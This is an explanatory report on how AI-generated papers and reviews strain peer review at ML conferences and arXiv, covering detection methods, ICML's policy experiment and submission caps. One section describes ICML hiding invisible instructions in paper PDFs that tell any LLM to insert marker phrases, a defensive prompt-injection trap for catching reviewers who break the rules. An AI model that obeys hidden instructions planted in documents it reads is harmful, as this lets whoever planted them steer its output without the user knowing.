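# Peer review under the rise of AI-generated research papers

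## How peer review works and why submissions have outgrown it

In peer review, other experts judge a research paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Scientists use it to decide which findings deserve attention, universities use it in hiring and promotion, and people outside a field take it as a sign that a result is credible. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind ChatGPT and similar systems, researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences. These conferences have grown for more than a decade, and their growth has recently sped up sharply. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text, have made papers much quicker to write, but the number of people able to check them has grown far more slowly than submissions.

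In September 2026, the chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) said that reviewers judge a paper's correctness (whether convincing evidence supports its main claims) and its significance (whether the finding is new and important). In the chairs' view, correctness is mostly objective, but verifying it can take an enormous amount of work. Significance depends on a research community's taste in problems.

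### From submission to decision

ICLR's current round, for its 2027 conference, is a fair example of the process. According to its call for papers, authors had to register an abstract by 18 September 2026 and upload the full paper by 25 September. They submit through OpenReview, a website that many conferences use to run their reviewing. Papers don't name their authors, and authors never learn who reviewed their work.

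Submissions first go through a desk check. ICLR's author guidelines allow the organisers to reject a paper outright, which is called desk rejection, if it reveals its authors or has more than nine pages of main text. The guidelines also forbid authors from submitting the same work to another venue at the same time. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers for its 2026 conference.

Next the organisers assign reviewers. Reviewers read the abstracts and "bid" on the papers they would like to review, and software combines the bids with an estimate of each reviewer's expertise. The software also has to avoid assigning papers to an author's friends or rivals. At NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, an author's conflicts of interest include a former doctoral supervisor and anyone who has written a research article with the author in the last three years. Authors can still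 abuse bidding by arranging for a friend to bid on their paper. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs say they relied less on bids because of such collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts, and more on automatic matching, which they suspect added errors of its own.

Three or four reviewers then read the paper, score it and explain their scores. Reviewers for ICLR's 2026 conference had from 10 October to 1 November 2025 to review all their assigned papers. They do not have to read the appendix, where authors often put full proofs and experimental details, so even a careful reviewer may not check the parts of a paper that are easiest to check.

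The authors see the reviews and answer them. This year ICLR released reviews on 5 November and gave authors until 18 November to reply and revise. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is stricter, allowing three exchanges of at most 5,000 characters each. These discussions can improve a paper, but they also wear people down. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end the argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair.

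An area chair oversees the reviews of a set of papers. ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, a guide for computational linguists, describes the job as supervising the reviewers and writing a "meta-review" that sums up their conclusions. Area chairs have a lot of influence. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs often sided with area chairs who argued for a paper against its reviewers, and they rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a flaw the reviewers had missed. More senior officials check the area chairs' recommendations before the authors get a decision. Decisions for ICLR 2027 are due on 16 December.

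The ICLR 2026 chairs accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408, and authors withdrew another 5,042. The official acceptance rate was 27.4% of all submissions, but 39% of the papers that stayed in until the end were accepted.

Whether a paper is accepted depends partly on luck, and did before LLMs existed. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. In 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had been repeated, which was similar to the 2014 result.

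### Journals and arXiv

A journal takes submissions all year. An editor invites individual experts to review each paper, and the authors may revise it several times before the editor decides. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which borrows some conference habits, keeps the workload fixed. Its *AE guide* sets a default of 12 papers a year for each action editor, the journal's counterpart of an area chair, and allows a week to desk-reject unsuitable ones. When TMLR opened in 2022, it had just over 150 action editors and 1,500 reviewers. At 12 papers a year each, 150 editors can handle 1,800 papers, or 150 a month, the capacity the journal announced. If more came in, it planned to pause submissions, because it had ruled out both slower reviews and higher quotas. Conferences have mostly done the opposite, taking whatever arrives by the deadline and then looking for enough reviewers.

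ArXiv is a free online archive where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post their papers. Its moderators briefly check that a submission is scholarly and on topic, but arXiv does no peer review before the paper goes online as a preprint. ICLR allows authors to post there while their paper is under review, so a result can circulate for months before any reviewer reports on it.

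### The load on reviewers

Researchers review papers as a service to their field, on top of their own work, and almost none are paid for it. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) writes that much of the reviewing falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. But in Bogner and Verdecchia's survey of 120 software engineering reviewers, 12 of the 14 who had written more than 36 conference reviews in a year held tenured posts. Their sample was mostly senior and European, so it may understate what juniors do. The survey also provides a rare estimate of the total load, roughly 25 to 32 reviews per person a year. Two-thirds of respondents called their load high or very high, and 110 of the 120 named overwork as an obstacle to writing better reviews.

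The average reviewing load at a conference is the number of submissions multiplied by the reviews each one receives, divided by the number of reviewers. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of 19,525 submissions, or 3.9 reviews per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. That load is manageable, but the trend is more worrying. Submissions rose by 68% from 11,603 the previous year (ICLR, 2026), while the list of reviewers grew by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. (The list is longer than the 18,054 who wrote reviews, possibly because some people signed up and delivered nothing.) ICLR nearly doubled the number of area chairs, from 823 to 1,634, so each had slightly fewer papers to oversee than the year before.

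Other conferences have also grown, at very different rates. Verma gives the count for the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, published its own figures.

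| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | up 68% in one year | ICLR |
| NeurIPS, main track | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | up 128% in five years | NeurIPS |
| AAAI | about half the 2026 figure (2025) | nearly 29,000 (2026) | about double in one year | Verma |
| CHI | 3,182 (2023) | 6,730 (2026) | up 112% in three years | Chen and colleagues |
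| FAccT | 812 (2025) | 985 (2026) | up 21% in one year | FAccT |

AAAI kept up by tripling its programme committee to 28,000 people, about one for every submission. NeurIPS had a similar ratio in 2025, with 20,518 reviewers. Recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people. The NeurIPS chairs say it makes a novice more likely to handle a paper. In 2025 they also filled many area-chair posts from self-nomination forms, which brought in more first-timers.

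An unofficial count puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 55,972, more than in all the conference's earlier years combined. The figure comes from a table in a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, shared a screenshot of the post on 8 October 2026. It is unclear from the post whether the count is of abstracts or full papers. The difference could be large, because authors sometimes register an abstract and never finish the paper.

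If all 55,972 submissions were full papers and each needed 3.9 reviews, ICLR would need about 218,000 reviews. The 18,054 people who reviewed in 2026 would each have to write 12, or about one every two days if they had the same three weeks. This single conference would then account for nearly half the yearly load that most of Bogner and Verdecchia's respondents already found high. To keep the load at 4.2 reviews each, ICLR would need about 52,000 reviewers.

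The real figure is probably lower than 12, because desk rejections reduce the number of papers that need review and ICLR requires authors to serve as reviewers. Anyone on three or more papers must review at least six, and each paper must have one author registered to review at least three, unless none of its authors is qualified. The supply of reviews therefore grows with the number of submissions, but not quite enough, since a paper that contributes three reviews uses 3.9.

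Journals depend on individual invitations, which are easier to turn down. In the software-engineering survey, 73 of 120 respondents had declined between three and ten journal requests in the past year, while the typical respondent had declined only one or two from conferences. Bogner and Verdecchia suspect this is partly because conference reviewing is more visible, since a place on a committee goes on a CV and hardly anyone sees a journal review.

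### Why submissions grew

Much of the growth came before any AI tool could write a paper. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*, a community-run count, lists 67 submissions to ICLR in 2013, 490 in 2017 and 1,013 in 2018. Chen and colleagues put the 2022 number at 3,422, and authors submitted those papers a year before ChatGPT came out. Submissions grew about 36% a year from 2018 to 2022 because the field was attracting people and money.

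Growth of this kind strains peer review even if nobody cheats or cuts corners, because a good reviewer takes years to train. ICLR's chairs point out that someone new to research may not be able to spot common mistakes in an experiment or tell whether a finding is new. In a fast-growing field, newcomers outnumber experts, and there may not be enough qualified reviewers.

A rough model shows the size of the effect. Suppose it takes four years to become a competent reviewer, nobody leaves the field, and everyone submits the same number of papers each year. If the field grows at a yearly rate *g*, there are (1 + *g*)⁴ researchers for each competent reviewer. That is about 1.2 at 5% growth and about 5 at 50%, which was roughly ICLR's pace between 2022 and 2025. The ratio is constant while growth is steady, so a conference can adapt to it. The load on each reviewer rises when growth speeds up or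 when each researcher begins to write more papers.

Organisers have responded by asking more of reviewers who are unprepared or work in a different field. Chen and colleagues note that reviewers get little formal training, and 64 of the 120 software engineers said that papers too far from their expertise were a frequent obstacle to good reviews. When ICLR released its latest reviews in November, one author posted a review whose writer admitted to lacking the background to assess the paper, according to *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a round-up of authors' complaints by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

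Rejected papers also add to submissions when they are sent out again. ICLR lets authors submit a rejected paper elsewhere, changed or not, and its chairs mention junior researchers who are resubmitting a backlog of good papers after poor reviews. If every attempt had a one-in-four chance of acceptance and authors never gave up, the average paper would go through four conferences and use about 16 reviews. Few authors are that persistent, but trying again is sensible when half of an accepted list could have come out differently. When an overloaded conference reviews a paper badly, the resubmission adds to the next conference's load.

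ICLR's chairs argue that AI has lowered the barrier to producing something that looks like a publication so far that people can generate "paper-shaped objects" whose main claims they can neither understand nor verify. The chairs also describe established researchers who feel pressed by a tight job market to use the tools and publish more. But the call for papers credits coding assistants, along with advances in theory and research infrastructure, with helping to produce more high-quality work, and suggests that a project might now take half the time it would have taken five years ago.

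It is harder to say how much of the recent surge is due to AI. Verma observes only that it coincides with rapid advances in LLMs. If ICLR had grown by 68% again, it would have received about 33,000 submissions for 2027. The reported figure is about 23,000 higher, despite new limits on how many papers an author may submit. The most plausible explanation for such a large break from the trend is that AI has made papers easier to write, though part of the excess could be resubmissions or abstracts that never became papers. But FAccT submissions rose by only 21%, even though its authors have the same tools, so easier writing alone doesn't produce a surge. The pressure to publish at a particular venue must also matter.

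AI has also made each paper harder to judge. Clumsy prose used to be a rough but quick warning that an author had taken little care, and an editor could act on it within minutes. AI has largely removed that warning. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen while "the underlying argument isn't quite there." An editor can discover that only by following the argument, which is the slow part of the job.

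## How much of the reviewing is written by AI

Reviewers have the same AI tools as authors, and heavy workloads and short deadlines give them good reason to use them. Researchers can't watch reviewers at work, so they infer AI use from the text of reviews, ask reviewers about it, or set traps to detect it. Their estimates vary widely by method.

### Estimating the share of AI text

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gave an influential early estimate, based on reviews from ICLR 2024, NeurIPS 2023, the robotics conference CoRL 2023 and the language-processing conference EMNLP 2023. Its method counts words to estimate how much of the text in a large collection is LLM-modified, meaning that an LLM wrote or substantially changed it. The method doesn't determine who wrote any particular review.

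The researchers compared about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, all written before ChatGPT came out, with reviews they had an LLM write from the papers and the reviewing instructions. They calculated how often each adjective appears in human and AI sentences, leaving out technical terms. They chose adjectives because these gave steadier results than other kinds of words. Some adjectives are strong clues, and in the ICLR 2024 reviews a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable".

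With these frequencies they could calculate how probable any sentence is if a person wrote it, P, and if an LLM wrote it, Q. For P, they multiplied together the human frequency of every adjective in the sentence and, for every adjective not in it, one minus that frequency. They then treated the new reviews as a mixture:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Here α is the share of sentences that are LLM-modified. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the value of α that makes the observed reviews most probable.

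To illustrate the calculation with a single word, suppose it appears in 1% of human sentences, 20% of AI sentences and 3% of the sentences in a new set of reviews. If α is the fraction of sentences in the new set written by AI, then 0.01(1 − α) + 0.20α = 0.03, so α is 0.02/0.19, or about 10.5%.

The same example shows why the method can't prove that a particular reviewer used an LLM. Out of 1,000 sentences, about 105 would be from an LLM and 895 from people. The word would appear in 21 of the AI sentences and 9 of the human ones. Accusing the writer of every sentence that contains the word would be wrong 30% of the time and would miss 84 of the 105 AI sentences. The estimate for the whole collection allows for both errors, but a reviewer who happens to like the word could still be wrongly accused. Some of the same researchers later used the method on the abstracts of scientific papers, where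 it has the same limit.

To check their method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% AI. The method's estimates of the AI share were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, and within 2.4 for CoRL 2022. The best alternative they tested, which classified texts one at a time, was off by as much as 11.2 points on conferences it had not been trained on.

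| Conference | Estimated share before ChatGPT | Estimated share after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% (2023) |

The true share before ChatGPT must have been close to zero, so the method slightly overestimates, but the increases are much larger than that error. The EMNLP figure is the least certain because there were no earlier EMNLP reviews to test the method on. Liang and colleagues also trained a separate model on reviews from 15 *Nature* journals and found no significant increase. That suggests machine-learning researchers started using the tools earlier than other scientists, though the comparison is too old to be strong evidence about journals today.

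A review can raise α even if every opinion in it came from a person, so a high α doesn't mean that LLMs were judging the papers. When the researchers had an LLM expand a reviewer's bullet points into full prose, the method counted the result as AI text. Having ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in human reviews hardly changed the estimate.

AI text was more common in reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline, in reviews whose writers rated their confidence at 2 or lower out of 5, and among reviewers who replied less to authors. These patterns fit the idea that hurried or unprepared reviewers turn to an LLM, but Liang and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause. They point out that people who take on too many reviews might both use an LLM and have no time for discussion.

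### Labelling whole reviews

In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported the results of running ICLR 2026's papers and reviews through an AI detector made by the company Pangram. The detector is a neural network trained to recognise the choices that LLMs tend to make when they write (Aerts, 2026, *How does Pangram work?*). The version used on the reviews sorts each one into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It labelled 15,899 reviews fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which reused the labels, gives the total as 75,800 reviews.

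This 21% can't be compared with the 10.6% for ICLR 2024 to show that AI reviewing doubled in two years, because the 21% is the share of reviews that are fully AI-generated, while the 10.6% is a share of text. If every reviewer had an LLM rewrite a tenth of their sentences, the share of text would be 10% and the share of fully AI-generated reviews would be zero.

If both analyses are right, we can still conclude that the share of AI text in ICLR reviews at least doubled. Emi found that AI-generated reviews are longer than others, so if 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated, they made up more than 21% of the text, even without counting reviews that an LLM had only edited.

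Pangram's labels are harder to verify. The company sells its detector, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences to use AI detection. To test the detector, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated, about 1 in 1,000 lightly AI-edited, and 1 in 10,000 heavily AI-edited. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would account for only about 760 of the 15,899 flagged reviews, so mistakes about purely human writing can't explain the result.

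*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) cites an outside test that supports the same conclusion. A blogger ran Pangram on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024, and it flagged none of them.

There is much less evidence on how well the detector separates reviews that an LLM wrote from reviews that an LLM only polished. Tests on old reviews can't measure this, because nobody was polishing reviews with ChatGPT in 2021. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Saha and colleagues that tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written when an LLM had only polished them. Some of Pangram's 21% could be human reviews that an LLM polished.

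Results for a single text can also be unstable. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram rated an essay of about 5,000 words 100% human, but rated a section of about 300 words from the same essay 100% AI, both with high confidence. deBoer says no LLM had any part in the essay. One case is weak evidence about the overall error rate, but conference reviews are usually a few hundred words long, much closer to the length of the section than of the essay. Pangram's figure is reasonable evidence that many ICLR reviews were largely AI-written, but much weaker evidence against any one reviewer.

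Emi found that the reviews Pangram labelled as AI-generated gave higher scores than the others, and took this as a sign that reviewers were letting an LLM judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but people who rely on an LLM may be more lenient anyway. Baumann and colleagues found that reviews of different papers resembled one another slightly more when Pangram had labelled them as AI-generated. This is a loss if the point of having several reviewers is that they notice different things.

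Baumann and colleagues also compared how well scores from human and AI-generated reviews predict ICLR's decisions, using 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for scores from AI-generated reviews. Part of this gap may not reflect review quality. Most reviews were not AI-generated, so a paper's average human score is usually based on more reviews and is less noisy. ICLR had also told area chairs which reviews looked AI-generated, and they may have given those reviews less weight.

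### The ICML experiment

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For its 2026 conference, it ran two policies side by side. The "conservative" policy kept the ban. The "permissive" policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors insisted on the ban for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred limited use and half were happy with either.

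Kim and colleagues used this arrangement to run a randomised experiment. They randomly picked a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, and assigned those papers only to reviewers under the ban. The remaining papers could have reviewers under either policy. They also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of the two policies and compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers.

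The policies made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale of 1 to 6. Reviewers were about equally confident. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher, but about half of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. Reviews of the same paper by the two randomised groups showed no difference in quality.

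AI may still affect reviewing. Neither policy allowed an LLM to judge a paper, so the experiment covered only help with reading and writing, and many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use, most often to brainstorm feedback or questions. The usual explanations were too much work, too little time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed.

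The true rates may be higher, because only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey, winners of ICML's top reviewing award were over-represented, and the organisers excluded anyone they had already caught. Kim and colleagues also report two other measures, one from running Pangram on a sample of reviews and one from a trap that ICML hid in the papers.

| Sign of LLM use | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
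|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught by ICML's trap | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported any use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The Pangram figures for the randomly assigned reviewers probably overstate cheating under the ban. ICML allowed inadvertent LLM use in tools such as grammar checkers, which could leave traces that a detector picks up. But Pangram cannot detect a reviewer who asks an LLM to explain a paper and then writes the review alone. The real rate of rule-breaking is unknown, but very likely far above 1.5%.

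When many people in both groups do the same thing, comparing the groups will understate its effect. But the ban did change behaviour. Pangram classed more reviews as human-written under the ban, and 62% of surveyed reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM mentioned the rules. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that disobedience alone can't explain the lack of an effect.

A rough calculation suggests that AI involvement did not inflate review scores by much. Pangram classed about 59% of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban, compared with 37% for the other papers, a gap of 22 percentage points. The published averages and their spread imply that the permissive policy changed scores by between −0.02 and +0.05 points. If all of that change came from the 22% of reviews whose writing the policy changed, dividing by 0.22 gives a shift of between about −0.1 and +0.2 points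 in each of their scores. The range could be wider because the Pangram figures come from a small sample.

But this applies only to reviewers whose behaviour depended on the policy. Reviewers who would hand the paper to an LLM under any rules behave the same way in both groups, so we can't learn anything about them from the comparison. Conferences worry about these reviewers most, and Emi's finding of inflated scores could still be true of them.

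ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on using LLMs, and 75 of the 160 in the survey had also used one. Nearly half of those who described their use said it helped them combine reviewers' views, a large part of writing a meta-review. Authors may therefore receive a meta-review written with AI help, based on reviews that were also written with AI help.

### Catching reviewers who break the rules

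ICML used hidden instructions, rather than writing style, to detect LLM-written reviews. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. The organisers also checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had found the instruction and was only mentioning it. They put the chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

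ICML caught 506 people using an LLM in 795 reviews after agreeing not to. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review as a condition of submitting papers. ICML desk-rejected the 497 submissions tied to them, about 2% of the total, which also penalised their co-authors. It deleted the 795 reviews and dismissed the 51 people who had used an LLM for more than half of theirs. Area chairs then had to look for replacements, which used up scarce reviewing time.

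The trap is strong evidence against the reviewers it catches, but it is easy to avoid. It mainly catches those who upload the PDF to an LLM and paste the answer straight into the review. Even then, the LLM may ignore the hidden instruction, though most of the models the organisers tested followed it more than 80% of the time. The trap was also publicly known for almost the whole review period, and some survey respondents already considered it obsolete.

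ICLR's looser rules for 2026 let reviewers use an LLM if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated reviews, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The organisers ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs then decided whether those reviews were poor. According to ICLR's retrospective, people flagged repeatedly for low-quality reviews will lose their place in the reviewer pool.

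This approach makes sense because detectors raise false alarms, and a false alarm then only takes up some of an area chair's time and doesn't get an author's paper rejected. It also spares reviewers who reached a sound judgement and used an LLM to tidy the prose. However, it adds work for area chairs, and a fluent AI-generated review may look adequate to someone who hasn't studied the paper.

Respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey disagreed about what to do if nobody can enforce detailed rules. Some wanted a complete ban, because they thought any permitted use would tempt reviewers to let the LLM do everything. Others said that such rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and would rather penalise bad reviews however they were written. The survey gives some support to both views. The ban clearly restrained many reviewers, but those who obeyed it gave up a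 tool that 76% of LLM users said saved time.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR has added a check that relies less on detecting AI prose. Reviewers must fill in an initial self-report without using AI, and the organisers can compare it with the final review. They will treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation, and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers. A reviewer could still retype an LLM's opinion, but would have to do so from the start and stay consistent. The guidelines also suggest that reviewers not use an LLM at all, since authors would rather have the reviewers' "unedited thoughts".

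## How arXiv, conferences and publishers limit and screen submissions

Policing reviewers does not reduce the number of papers that need reviewing. Since October 2025, arXiv and several conferences have also restricted what authors may submit, who may submit and how often.

### ArXiv's rule on survey articles and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv tightened its computer science rules for survey articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion without reporting new results. Under the new rule, set out in *Attention Authors*, a journal or conference must peer-review and accept such a paper before its authors submit it to arXiv. Authors must supply proof, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

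ArXiv was receiving hundreds of survey articles a month in computer science, too many for its volunteer moderators. These papers used to be rare and mostly good. But a survey needs no experiment, proof or new data, so an LLM can produce one easily. ArXiv complained that many of the surveys it received were little more than annotated bibliographies.

ArXiv called this a change of practice, not of policy, because it had never officially accepted either kind of paper. Moderators had let them in at their own discretion. ArXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists research articles, theses and conference proceedings among the things it typically accepts, and opinion pieces among those it doesn't. However, the same page allows books and book chapters that review a field. The change still affected authors who were used to posting surveys. Ordinary research papers stayed exempt, including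 those on the social effects of technology. Fields outside computer science were also exempt, though arXiv said it might extend the rule to them if they had the same problem.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rule hurts young and less-resourced authors most. A survey or an argument doesn't require expensive computing, so it is one of the few kinds of paper they can write as well as anyone. They must now wait for a journal or conference to accept it before posting it. ICLR takes about 12 weeks after the full-paper deadline to announce decisions, and most submissions are not accepted.

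Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Young authors face these delays too, so they gain something from a stricter rule. But this doesn't fully answer Casper, because a student who has written one good survey is not among the people Dietterich describes. The rule also shifts work to conference reviewers, who are just as short of time. A conference has to find three or four people to review a survey that a moderator could skim in minutes.

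### Endorsements and bans

ArXiv next focused on first-time authors. Singh (2025) interviewed Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, and reports that its rejection rate had climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg thought the increase came mainly from newcomers. His son had asked an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Within five minutes, they had a professional-looking paper with no technical content, instructions for submitting it to arXiv, and advice to register with an institutional email address.

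New arXiv authors once needed only an academic email address to submit. Since 21 January 2026, they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. An endorser can ask what a paper is about, while an email address only shows some link to an institution. The rule makes submitting harder for serious outsiders who know nobody in the field, and it doesn't limit established authors who post too much.

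In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit LLM output without checking it. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence". Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives Dietterich's examples, which include a reference to a paper that doesn't exist and a remark the LLM left in the text, such as a reminder to replace illustrative numbers with real ones. Dietterich argues that if the authors missed these, readers can't trust anything else in the paper. Authors may still use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

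Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the bans enforce existing standards. Software flags suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. Dietterich had announced that authors returning from a ban would need peer-reviewed acceptance for everything they submitted, but Sigurðsson says arXiv asks for this only in some cases and usually stops after three accepted papers. Co-authors who agreed to be named on the paper share the blame. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and punish the person responsible.

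Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed the bans as a measure against paper mills, which sell papers to people who want publications. Reese Richardson, another research-integrity specialist, doubted that arXiv could enforce them. Richardson pointed to a study in which Zhao and colleagues, including Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. They estimate that authors will post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and hear the appeals. The bans would be a weak deterrent if staff pursued only one offending paper in 20, because an author could then expect to post about 20 before being banned.

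Authors can also easily remove the evidence by checking the references and deleting the LLM's remarks, then post an equally empty paper without risking a ban. Sigurðsson acknowledges that detection tools are useful only for a short time because AI improves and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

### The cap of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month, whatever their field. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Writing a paper used to take long enough that few people submitted often, and moderators could restrict those who did. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author, which requiring endorsements for newcomers can't address.

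A rejected paper still counts towards the limit of two because a moderator had to look at it, according to 闻乐 (2026), who writes for the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Revised versions don't count towards this limit. An older limit of three active submissions at a time also still applies to authors.

Cutts (2026) writes in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* that there are about 300 volunteer moderators. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record number of submissions in October, the cap's first month.

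| Month | Submissions to arXiv | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | Boboris |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | Cutts |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | Boboris |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | Singh |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | Boboris |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | Times Higher Education |

Submissions grew by just under 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, by 26% the next year and by 55% the year after. Growth was fastest in arXiv's AI category, where submissions rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while submissions in other categories roughly doubled.

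September's submissions average about 135 per moderator, or six each weekday. Moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day, but Ginsparg told Singh that a quick look no longer works on fluent AI-written papers. If a more careful reading takes 15 minutes, 135 papers take 34 hours of unpaid work a month. Moderators in the busiest categories presumably have much more work. September's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

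Submissions rose 4.4% from September to October, so the cap did not reduce them immediately. The rise was close to the previous year's average growth of 3.7% a month, but one month is too little data to judge the cap's effect. October is often busier than September, and many authors may have waited until after ICLR's September deadline to post their papers, so the rise might have been larger without the cap.

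The total could also keep growing even if everyone obeys the limit of two papers a month. Most researchers write fewer than that, and about 21,000 people submitting two each would match October's figure. ArXiv counts only the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noticed. A team of four could post eight papers a month this way.

ArXiv's stated aim is to share moderators' time more fairly, and the monthly total of submissions is weak evidence of whether the cap does that. It would be better to compare submissions per person, the rejection rate and waiting times before October with those after it. The cap could improve all three even if the total kept rising.

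Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap misses the people causing the problem. A paper mill can get around it by rotating submitters, while a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work must hold one back, and so must a student posting thesis chapters. If a small share of authors is to blame, Avasthi says, arXiv should target them. It could also automate more of the checking and prioritize papers that link to their raw data, code and version histories, which honest researchers already have and a paper mill would find hard to fake in bulk.

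ArXiv had already tried letting moderators limit individual authors at their discretion, but someone has to judge each case, and arXiv has little capacity for that. A uniform cap requires almost no judgement. Most of the authors it unintentionally restricts have to wait a few weeks, which is similar to the delays that Dietterich says careful authors already face. The case for the cap would weaken if it became permanent, and Avasthi notes that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting it.

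Cutts reports that the Center for Open Science went further and paused submissions to its general preprint server indefinitely in August 2025. Cutts suggests that slower publishing may be good for science, since more papers do not necessarily mean more progress.

### Quotas at conferences and journals

ICLR introduced two quotas for its 2027 conference. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and each author may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer must have published at least one paper at a listed venue, and the list includes the main conferences in machine learning, language processing, computer vision and robotics. Unlike arXiv, ICLR counts every co-author, so a team can't get round the limits by taking turns submitting. The organisers flag excess papers during the abstract submission period and desk-reject some at random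 if the authors haven't withdrawn enough by the full-paper deadline.

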